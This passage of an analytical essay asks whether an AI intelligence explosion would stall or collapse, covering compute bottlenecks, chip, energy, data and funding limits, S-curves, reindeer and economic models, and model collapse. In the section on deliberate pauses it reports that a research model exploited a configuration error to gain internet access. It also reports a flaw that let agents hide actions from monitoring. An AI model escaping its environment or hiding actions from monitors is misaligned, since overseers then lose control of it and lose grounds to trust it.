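The distance to the ceiling is the weakest input to Forethought's forecast. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork, and they attach the warning "garbage in, garbage out" to the results. They add that their assumption of a steady decline in r could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling if further gains required huge experiments, or they might hold up until software was within a factor of ten of it. Critics have focused more on the first possibility, which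 would end the acceleration much sooner.

### Whether experiments need more computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson counts this among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Past a certain point, extra thinking might not speed up progress without more chips.

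How serious the problem is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a laboratory short of computing power can compensate with more careful thought, and an explosion requires only that r be above 1. When σ is below 1, the fixed number of experiments limits research output, however many AI researchers are at work. An explosion could then happen only if software progress would accelerate even with a constant human workforce. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this condition fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

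Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. In their first version, σ is 2.58, so computing power and labour are good substitutes. In the second, it is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

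The results differ because the first version counts raw computing power, while the second counts experiments at the scale of the company's largest models. The price of computing power fell sharply while salaries rose, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when they can replace an expensive input with a cheap one. But as the largest models grew, the price of an experiment at that scale rose faster than salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they had no substitute for them.

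We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they had to estimate many of the salaries. They also assumed that research computing was always one third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would not distort the results, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second result is especially vulnerable because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

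Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could catch errors before running an experiment or stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Small experiments can also replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

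Whitfill and Wu's second version answers part of this. An efficiency gain makes experiments cheaper, but it also lets the company train a more powerful model with the same chips. If useful experiments have to grow in scale with that model, the number the company can run doesn't rise. Extrapolating from small experiments raises that number once, but the limit remains unless AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating. The dispute depends on whether the most valuable experiments must always approach the scale of the latest model.

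Even without a strict limit, research progress may depend so much on computing power that the feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill attribute about two thirds of research output to computing power, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI labour can then affect only the remaining third, which cuts the returns about threefold and puts them below 1. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of the returns only from 4 to 3 at this step. With a threefold cut, their final estimate would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with experiments, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams.

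A separate problem is that some software improvements work only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose findings Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimated that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If this pattern is fixed, better algorithms would eventually stop helping a company whose stock of chips wasn't growing. But the pattern may have arisen because computing power was growing, so researchers looked for methods suited to large runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that suit it.

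### Where the feedback loop stood in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI already contributes enough to AI research for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to this score. They also assume that software efficiency and research effort have grown at the same rate, each roughly tripling every year, which makes r about 1. For acceleration to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which is roughly 15% more research per point.

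Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Studies at that time found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic's technical staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain.

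The fourfold figure comes from employees' judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that software efficiency is improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research effort still tripling, their formula would then require only about 7% per point, which the 9% figure would already exceed. Whether the estimate passes the threshold therefore depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, as Tadepalli's odds do.

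A loop below the threshold can still speed up research. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025. With such a loop, progress would slow again if computing power and staff stopped growing. The loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth reflects how heavily OpenAI's researchers rely on AI, but it doesn't measure how much they have discovered with it.

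METR has more direct evidence on how soon AI researchers run out of ideas. Cunningham and others there had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. This is only one task, and the agents' curve comes from a single run, but the result is consistent with current AI finding the easy improvements and then getting stuck.

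AI that helps with only some parts of the work might produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency roughly doubles, but further work on the cheaper process can save at most another 0.5 units. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the second process too, which can start another spurt.

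## Whether chips, energy, data or money would run out first

An AI company that has found most of the software improvements its chips allow can still grow by adding chips, but this also takes electricity, training data and money. At the end of 2026, money was the first limit for heavily indebted data-centre builders, while memory chip shortages and construction delays held back the richest companies. These limits don't have to end growth permanently, because new factories can ease the shortages within years and growth may come from hardware instead of software.

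### Chips and memory

With more chips, a company can train larger models, run more experiments and operate more AI researchers at once. Chip sales are growing quickly. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Revenue is only a rough guide to computing power, because prices change and newer chips do more work per dollar.

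Memory is one of the tightest limits. AI processors rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, its latest type, and expects the shortage to worsen that year and continue into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Its South Korean rival SK Hynix warns that the shortage could last through 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026).

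Extra spending relieves this shortage only slowly. Samsung is raising its capital spending by 62% in 2026, to $63 billion, but still expects the gap between demand and supply to widen, according to Новини.LIVE's *Samsung предупредила о еще большем дефиците памяти в 2027 году* (2026). The next generations of HBM have larger chips with more layers, so each one takes up more of a factory's capacity. Manufacturers can switch production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but this leaves less memory for phones and laptops, and the number of lines is limited. New factories take years to build. A $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

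Memory makers have an interest in predicting strong demand, as TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026) points out, but their customers are acting on the same expectation. Long-term agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. NVIDIA's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes the latest part of that rise mainly to multiyear memory contracts. There is less evidence to support the forecast for 2029 and 2030.

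A shortage like this slows the growth of total computing power but doesn't reduce the total. Suppose companies install 1, 2 and 4 units of computing power in three successive years, giving them 7 in total. If a memory shortage then limits them to 4 new units a year, the total rises to 11, 15 and 19, provided the older chips still work. Annual growth falls from 133% to 57%, 36% and then 27%.

### Electricity and data centres

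The power supply limits how many chips can run at once. Oracle, which rents out computing power, plans to add 7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of its 2028 financial year, roughly tripling its total to more than 10 gigawatts, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Those 7 gigawatts could supply more than five million American homes, at about 750,000 homes per gigawatt.

Power shortages have persisted across the industry (The Business Times, *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, 2026). Power stations, transmission lines and grid connections take years to build, and many need official permission. Data-centre construction is also slow. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and that Microsoft had spent less than expected in the quarter partly because other companies were late in delivering data-centre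 capacity (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

These delays come from the time construction takes, and energy is far from running out. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that energy captured on Earth could support about a 100,000-fold increase in chip production. A shortage of electricity could therefore slow an explosion for several years without setting its final limit.

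### Training data

Developers train language models largely on text that people have written, and people write new text far more slowly than companies can build data centres. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if they kept growing at the recent pace. Developers can then reuse the same text, buy private data or train models on AI-generated material. A company that runs out of new text still has its old text and everything its models have learned from it.

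A shortage of data may matter less for AI research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that AI companies can generate all the data they need to automate their own work. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists outside the AI companies pass much of the knowledge from person to person, and because chip designers must test many ideas in physical experiments. A data shortage is therefore more likely to delay better hardware than better software.

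### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that this was 84% more than a year earlier, and puts their combined plans for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion.

For most of the four, this is more than their businesses can pay for. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and capital spending) of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Only Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech’s AI debt more closely* reports that the investment firm Man Group calculates that all four companies' capital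 spending may exceed the cash they generate in both 2026 and 2027.

Borrowing has filled much of the gap, but lenders have become cautious. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September (Parekh 2026, *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*). Lenders are most worried about borrowers that depend on future revenue. In the three months to early December, the extra interest investors demanded to hold AI-related bonds instead of safe ones rose by 1.18 percentage points for a typical data-centre project but by only 0.15 points for the four largest companies, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, would have had to pay about 17.5% on unsecured bonds, and it plans to avoid such borrowing through 2027.

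Large companies would find it hard to stop spending suddenly. Alphabet has promised suppliers and landlords more than $1 trillion, over two years of revenue, and plans to raise capital spending significantly in 2027. Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, by which time it intends to pay for growth without outside funding.

Spending can't keep growing at 84% a year for long, even if lenders regain confidence. Parekh puts peak AI investment at 3.6% of the American economy, compared with 2.2% for the railways at their peak. If it grew by 84% a year from there, it would pass 20% of the economy within three years, unless AI made the economy grow far faster. Spending also grows faster than the amount of equipment it buys, because shortages raise prices. In the third quarter, SK Hynix kept about 80% of its revenue as operating profit, which suggests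 that data-centre builders were paying it far more than the memory cost to make.

Funding can fall and recover much faster than factories can be built. Lenders cut back within three months, and rising revenue could bring them back as quickly. Customers already pay for much of what the data centres do. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's cloud business grew by 48%. But if memory makers don't start a factory in 2027, supply may fall short around 2030. SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value between the middle of the year and late October, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If memory makers respond by cancelling factories, a short interruption in funding could cause a shortage lasting years.

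### How growth might pass from software to hardware

One kind of growth can end while another is just starting. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops in AI development. In the software loop, AI improves the methods and data used to train AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better chipmaking tools, so existing factories produce more computing power. In the chip production loop, AI-controlled robots mine materials, build chip factories and run them, and the extra chips run more AI.

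The table gives their estimates for each loop. The last column shows how far each could raise effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | 6 |
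| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 on Earth, and 9 more using all the sun's energy |

The later loops are slower because they involve physical work. A company can use a new training method almost at once, but a better chip makes little difference until factories have produced it in large numbers. Davidson and his co-authors calculate from NVIDIA's past sales that doubling the number of AI chips would take about 12 months. AI is also likely to automate chip production last, partly because robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

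The later loops are nevertheless more likely to accelerate. Each past doubling of hardware research effort led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. With full automation, twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots and factories, so even a slight improvement in robot design would accelerate growth. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, although innovation has more than made up for such scarcity so far. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. They call these estimates very rough and do not account for regulation or war.

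Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario with a pause in the middle. Software improves about a thousandfold, and then its progress slows. Later, the hardware loops start slowly and eventually become extremely fast. More and better chips also make new software improvements possible, so they could partly revive the software loop.

The two phases could differ greatly in length. A thousandfold improvement is ten doublings, which would take ten months at one doubling a month. The hardware loops could expand by 11 orders of magnitude on Earth, or about 37 doublings. At one doubling a year, roughly the recent growth rate of NVIDIA's AI chip revenue, that would take 37 years. At one every three months, it would take a little over nine years.

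AI could also shorten the delays in the hardware loops. Davidson and colleagues argue that physical growth can be very fast, noting that a fruit fly population, brains included, can double in about a day. They don't claim that factories could match this, since a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI speeds up chip-making so much that there is no noticeable pause. In their "gradual" scenario, there is no software burst, and all three loops together accelerate slowly from the start.

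The hardware loops might not take over after a software burst. If the burst ended before AI could do chip research or control capable robots, those loops would still depend on people. Someone would also have to keep paying for factories during the pause, for years before the factories earned anything. This looks like a serious weakness after late 2026, when lenders became wary even though AI revenue was still growing fast. A government or a company with enough cash could pay for the factories without those lenders.

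### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves and Modis's reply

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made a more general version of this argument in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, and that as it nears its limits, people have a reason to develop a different one, which begins its own S-curve. His main example is computing, which moved from mechanical devices through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Individual technologies levelled off, but the computing power that a dollar could buy kept growing. Kurzweil also expected the growth rate itself to keep rising.

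Theodore Modis, a physicist who specialises in forecasting, replied that the whole sequence may itself be an S-curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 13 lists of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology, and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to them. He judged the logistic curve more plausible. On that curve, the rate of change had already peaked and would fall from then on. Modis later applied the argument directly to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Myth* (2006).

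Computing power can follow an S-curve overall even if new technologies keep arriving on schedule. If each technology adds ten doublings of computing power, five technologies add 50. But if the first adds ten and each later one adds half as many as the one before, the total never exceeds 20, however many technologies arrive.

The size of each technology's gains and the time between successive technologies would help show whether Kurzweil or Modis is right. Kurzweil's view implies that the gains hold up and the intervals get shorter, while Modis's implies that the gains shrink or the intervals lengthen. Lists of historical milestones are poor evidence for either view, because someone has to decide which events count and people remember more of the recent ones. This can make change appear to accelerate even when it doesn't.

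Chips offer a better test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips of the current kind could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude, and chip technology as a whole by at most about 6. The higher figure comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase one bit of information. If engineers achieved most of the first 2 orders of magnitude without getting a different kind of chip into mass production, that would support Modis's view. A new kind of chip with plenty of room to improve would support Kurzweil's, at least until it reached its own limit.

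Modis is probably right that growth will follow an S-curve over a long enough period. Even if chips could use all the sun's energy, the estimates for the three loops add up to about 32 orders of magnitude of growth, although a different way of computing might raise that total. But an S-curve can flatten very late, after growth far larger than anything so far, and it ends in a stall rather than a collapse.

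### Deliberate pauses

People can also stop growth while chips, energy, data and money are all still available. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

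Some safety questions remained open after the restart. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

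OpenAI still had its chips, trained models and research methods on 1 October, so the pause used up nothing it needed to continue. An 11-day delay is small when AI capability takes months to double, but it would matter more in a fast explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's example, software at first doubles every 11 days, so an 11-day pause would delay progress by one doubling. The explosion would take 11 days longer but could still go as far.

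One company's pause doesn't stop its rivals. An industry-wide halt would need a law or an agreement, and it could last as long as governments enforced it. AI companies could then resume roughly where they had stopped, if someone had paid to maintain the equipment and keep the staff.

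## What would turn a stall into a collapse

Shortages of chips, money or new ideas can end growth while leaving everything already built in working order. Premise 4 is the further claim that upkeep will then require more than the remaining supplies can provide. This happens most easily when growth has relied on a stock of resources that nobody replenishes. It can also happen when people notice a shortage too late to slow down.

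### Stores, flows and delays

Suppose a service starts with one user at step 1, the number doubles at every step, and each user needs one unit per step from a store of 1,000 units. By the end of step 9, users have consumed 511 units. At step 10 there are 512 users but only 489 units left, and at step 11 nobody gets anything. Doubling the store to 2,000 units delays the shortage by just one step, and a store of a million units delays it only until step 20.

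If the store is replaced by a supply of 100 new units at every step, and unused units spoil, the number of users reaches 64 at step 7 and can then level off at 100 for as long as the supply continues.

Users can still overshoot a renewing supply if growth responds to shortages with a delay. Suppose the operator must order each doubling two steps ahead. During step 8, 128 users share 100 units, so the operator sees the shortage and stops ordering. But the operator has already ordered the doublings for steps 9 and 10, so the number of users climbs to 512 before it falls back to 100.

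The size of the overshoot depends on how much the number of users grows during the delay. If it grew by 10% a step instead of doubling, it would exceed the limit by at most a third after the same delay. Faster growth can therefore make the fall deeper even when the supply is renewable. The fall is deeper still if the extra users damage the source of the supply.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

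In August 1944, the United States Coast Guard put 29 young reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, as emergency food for a radio station that it soon abandoned. The island had no wolves, and people rarely hunted there. *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1968) reports that the herd grew to about 1,350 by 1957 and 6,000 by the summer of 1963. When the biologist David Klein returned in 1966, he found 42 live reindeer and many skeletons.

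The reindeer's main winter food was lichen, a store that had built up over many years and grew back slowly. Klein, in *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1987), reports that lichen covered 74% of his test plots in 1957 and 13% in 1963. In 1985, 22 years after the herd's peak, the living lichen weighed 8% as much per square metre as on a neighbouring island that reindeer had never reached.

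The animals' condition was a poor guide to how much food was left. In 1957, when they had already badly depleted the lichen in places, they were much heavier than domestic reindeer. By 1963 the herd had more than quadrupled and the adults weighed about 40% less, but that only brought them down to the weight of domestic reindeer.

Biologists disagree about how much the loss of lichen contributed to the crash. In a 1968 paper, which Lee (2023) reprints in *Note to File*, Klein attributed the crash to a combination of overgrazed lichen, too many animals competing for what remained, their poor condition at the start of winter, and record snow. The bones of the dead animals contained no marrow fat, a sign of starvation.

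Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), argue that the winter of 1963–64 was decisive. Before the crash, the herd was still growing by about 28% a year. Klein had reported a fall in the number of calves per cow, but they attribute this to his use of the wrong sample for 1957. They also argue that a food shortage would have reduced the herd over several years. On St Paul, another island in the Bering Sea, a herd that peaked in 1938 took 12 years to shrink almost to nothing. Severe winters can also kill most of a sparse population. Caribou on Bathurst Island in Arctic Canada fell by 83% in one year, when there was only about one animal for every 30 square kilometres.

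Miller and colleagues say the reindeer would have crashed even if lichen had been abundant. St Paul is evidence against this, because it also had record snow that winter and, according to Klein, its reindeer survived well. Klein and two climatologists later reconstructed the weather and concluded that deep, crusted snow had cut the animals off from food that was already scarce, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*. Overgrazing probably left the herd with little food to spare, and the harsh winter then caused the crash.

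The crash wasn't inevitable. Klein notes that reindeer on the island of South Georgia had apparently levelled off at about 4,000. The survivors on St Matthew included only one known male, which was probably infertile. The last reindeer died around 1982, while the lichen was slowly growing back, so the herd didn't die out from hunger. After a crash, a population or an industry may fail to recover because it has lost one essential part, even if its supplies return.

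### Roodman's explosion that becomes an implosion

A similar reversal can occur in a model of the whole economy. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied gross world product, the value of the world's annual output, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are rough because they come mainly from multiplying estimated populations by a subsistence income of about $400 a year in 1990 dollars. For 10,000 BCE, an estimated population of four million gives a gross world product of $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. The most recent doubling took 19 years, while the earliest ones probably took millennia.

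Researchers had fitted smooth curves to this kind of data before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman wanted a model that allowed for accidents of history, such as a plague or an early invention. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), uses this equation for output, Y:

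dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is power-law growth with exponent p = 1 + B, where s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is. The second term covers wear and loss, so δ is normally negative. The last term adds random shocks, dW, and σ sets their size.

Even without the shocks, the equation has a tipping point when B is positive and δ is negative. Losses rise in proportion to output, but reinvestment rises faster, so a large enough economy explodes and a smaller one shrinks. In a related model of Roodman's with several inputs, the economy eventually exploded when capital, skills and technology all started at 0.03117 on his scale, but decayed when they all started at 0.03107.

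Roodman's preferred estimate of B for the historical data is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, if losses are ignored, each doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 46%. Starting from 2019, the fitted model's median year for reaching infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The date becomes 2041 if the data go back to 1 million BCE, or 2060 if those data also have yearly figures after 1950 instead of one per decade. Fitting the same equation to population alone gives 2175.

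In the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is right and continues to hold, which Roodman doesn't believe. He tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

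Nothing in this equation can run out. At the end of the paper, Roodman therefore lets growth deplete natural resources, R, in the model with several inputs:

Y = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3 × R^0.1

Here A is technology, K is capital, P is population and H is skills. Resources grow by 0.1% a year, which represents sunlight, and production uses up an amount equal to 1% of output. Resources therefore shrink whenever output is more than a tenth of the stock. In the simulation, resources start plentiful, and their slow growth brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Output then rises sharply, resources plunge, and output falls to zero with them.

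The small exponent on R helps explain why the reversal comes so late. If nothing else changes, losing half the resources lowers output by only 7%, and losing 99% lowers it by 37%. Growth in the other inputs can easily make up for the early losses, so the economy keeps expanding and using up its resources until almost nothing is left. In the equation, output falls to zero when resources run out, however advanced the technology.

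Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, and points out that people change their behaviour when circumstances change. In the model, each unit of output always does the same amount of damage, but people could switch to cleaner energy and use it to purify water or remove carbon from the air. He treats the result as a sign that accelerating economies are unstable. He chose the rate of depletion for illustration, so the simulation doesn't forecast when an implosion would happen or how likely one is.

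In an AI explosion, borrowed money might play the role of these resources, because it can pay for running costs as well as expansion. Data-centre builders commit to projects years ahead, so new capacity could keep arriving after demand had levelled off, and some builders might then go bankrupt. But their chips would still work, and anyone who bought them cheaply would need to earn only enough to run and maintain them.

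### What would outlast an AI boom

Knowledge lasts much longer than equipment. In Roodman's example with several inputs, capital decays by 3% a year and technology by 0.1%. Without reinvestment, half the capital would be gone in 23 years and half the technology in almost 700. When he fitted his main equation to the record from 1 million BCE, the estimated loss was about 0.004% a year. He considers this implausibly low for machines or skills, but reasonable if ideas are the stock that matters most in the long run.

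Algorithms and trained models are knowledge of this kind, but the chips that run them wear out. If deliveries of new chips stopped, the loss of computing capacity would depend on how long chips last and how old the existing ones were. The table compares three cases. In the first two, every chip works for exactly six years. In the third, a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, whatever their age. These lifetimes are illustrative assumptions.

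| Years after the last delivery | Six-year life, deliveries had been steady | Six-year life, deliveries had doubled every year | A tenth fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 83% | 98% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 95% | 81% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 73% |
| 4 | 33% | 76% | 66% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% | 59% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 53% |

During a boom in which chip deliveries double every year, the latest year's chips make up just over half the total. Because so many chips are new, capacity falls little for about three years after deliveries stop, which gives people time to restart production. If they fail, most of the capacity disappears over the next three years.

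Fast growth also makes upkeep cheap compared with peak spending. To keep a constant number of chips that last six years, operators have to replace an average of a sixth of them each year. If deliveries had been doubling, those replacements would equal only a third of the final year's deliveries, so operators could cut their orders by two thirds and still maintain their capacity in the long run. If deliveries had been steady, every new chip was already a replacement, and any lasting cut would reduce capacity.

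This is a serious problem for premise 4. Investors could stop funding expansion and still leave more than enough money for maintenance. The larger danger is to suppliers, because factories built for a boom might not survive a two-thirds fall in orders. If so many closed that nobody could make replacements, a stall could turn into a decline several years later.

Even then, the remaining AI would be as skilled as before. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so a company that had lost 90% of its chips could still run its best models, but fewer copies of them. Better software could also offset some of the loss. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, an 11% annual gain in efficiency would keep the amount of AI work constant. But a company whose software had already stopped improving would not have these gains.

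### AI trained on AI output

A series of models might deteriorate if each one learned from the output of the one before, although a single trained model doesn't. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this problem, which researchers call model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their finding that indiscriminate training on AI output causes "irreversible defects". Rare events disappear from the models' output, and the models' behaviour becomes much narrower.

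For example, suppose one in every 1,000 words of human text is a particular rare word, and each model learns from 1,000 words written by the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of not containing the rare word. A model trained without the word can't write it, so no later model can learn it.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides sampling: a model may be too limited to represent its data exactly, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. The review describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on AI output, and says it typically appears within a few generations if developers add too little fresh real data.

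But developers can keep their original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it, and *SynthSentry* (2026) lists this approach among the known ways to prevent collapse.

Suppose each generation of a model estimates the average height of a population from 100 measurements, then generates 100 new ones around its estimate for the next generation, with the spread of heights known and fixed. If each set replaces the last, the expected squared error grows to 2, 3 and 4 times that of the first estimate over the next three generations, and keeps rising without limit. If each generation keeps all the earlier sets, the error grows to 1.25, 1.36 and 1.42 times the original and never exceeds 1.65 times, because each new set is a smaller share of the total and its errors matter less.

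Theoretical results differ on how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical setting, collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, but argues that the result changes if even 1% of the data stays real. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can stall, no longer improving with more data, without getting worse each generation.

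The term "model collapse" covers both a stall and a collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a much larger error than a model would have after training on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could collapse and still be better than its predecessor. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a measure closer to a fall in capability. It counts the generations until performance drops below a set threshold, with each generation trained on some human-written data but a smaller share of it than the last.

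Checking synthetic data also helps. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which an AI system generates many practice questions and selects those that target the current model's weaknesses. A strong, verified source then supplies the answers. Developers train each new version from the same base model, using all the verified data collected so far, to keep faults in one version from passing directly into the next.

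Verification works better for some parts of AI research than for others. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, but they may need months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. *SynthSentry* also notes that the existing remedies assume that developers control the training process, know which model produced the data, or have reliable labels. All of these assumptions may be false for text collected from the internet.

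But developers can test a new model and keep using the old one if the new one is worse. The old model's knowledge of current events would go out of date, but its other abilities would remain. Model collapse could therefore end progress, but it would lower the best available capability only if developers failed to notice the decline or had deleted the older models and data.

### Destruction without exhaustion

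War, an accident or loss of control over AI could bring down even a society with plenty of chips, energy and money. Roodman lists pandemics, nuclear winter, a collapse caused by AI and resource depletion as possible disasters. Such events could also destroy knowledge that would survive an ordinary stall, for instance by killing the specialists who know how to make advanced chips.

Speed can make these disasters more likely by leaving less time for precautions. Suppose an explosion consists of 20 generations of AI, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 18%, whether a generation takes a year or a month. But if a year of testing prevents half of these catastrophes and a month prevents none, the risk is about 10% on the yearly schedule and still 18% on the monthly one. Slower development lowers the risk here only because people use the extra time to make the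 systems safer.

Other dangers depend on calendar time. If there is a 1% chance each year of a war that destroys the chip industry, an explosion that lasts 20 months has a 1.7% chance of being interrupted, compared with 18% for one that lasts 20 years. A short explosion is therefore more likely to reach its plateau, but a war could still destroy the industry afterwards.

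## What cities, populations and civilisations show about accelerating growth

World population growth accelerated for about two thousand years, then slowed without a collapse. It is one of the few cases of super-exponential growth whose ending people can already study. Research on cities and ancient societies has produced more pessimistic accounts, in which growth makes crises more frequent or makes societies take more resources to maintain.

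### A population curve that reached infinity in 2026

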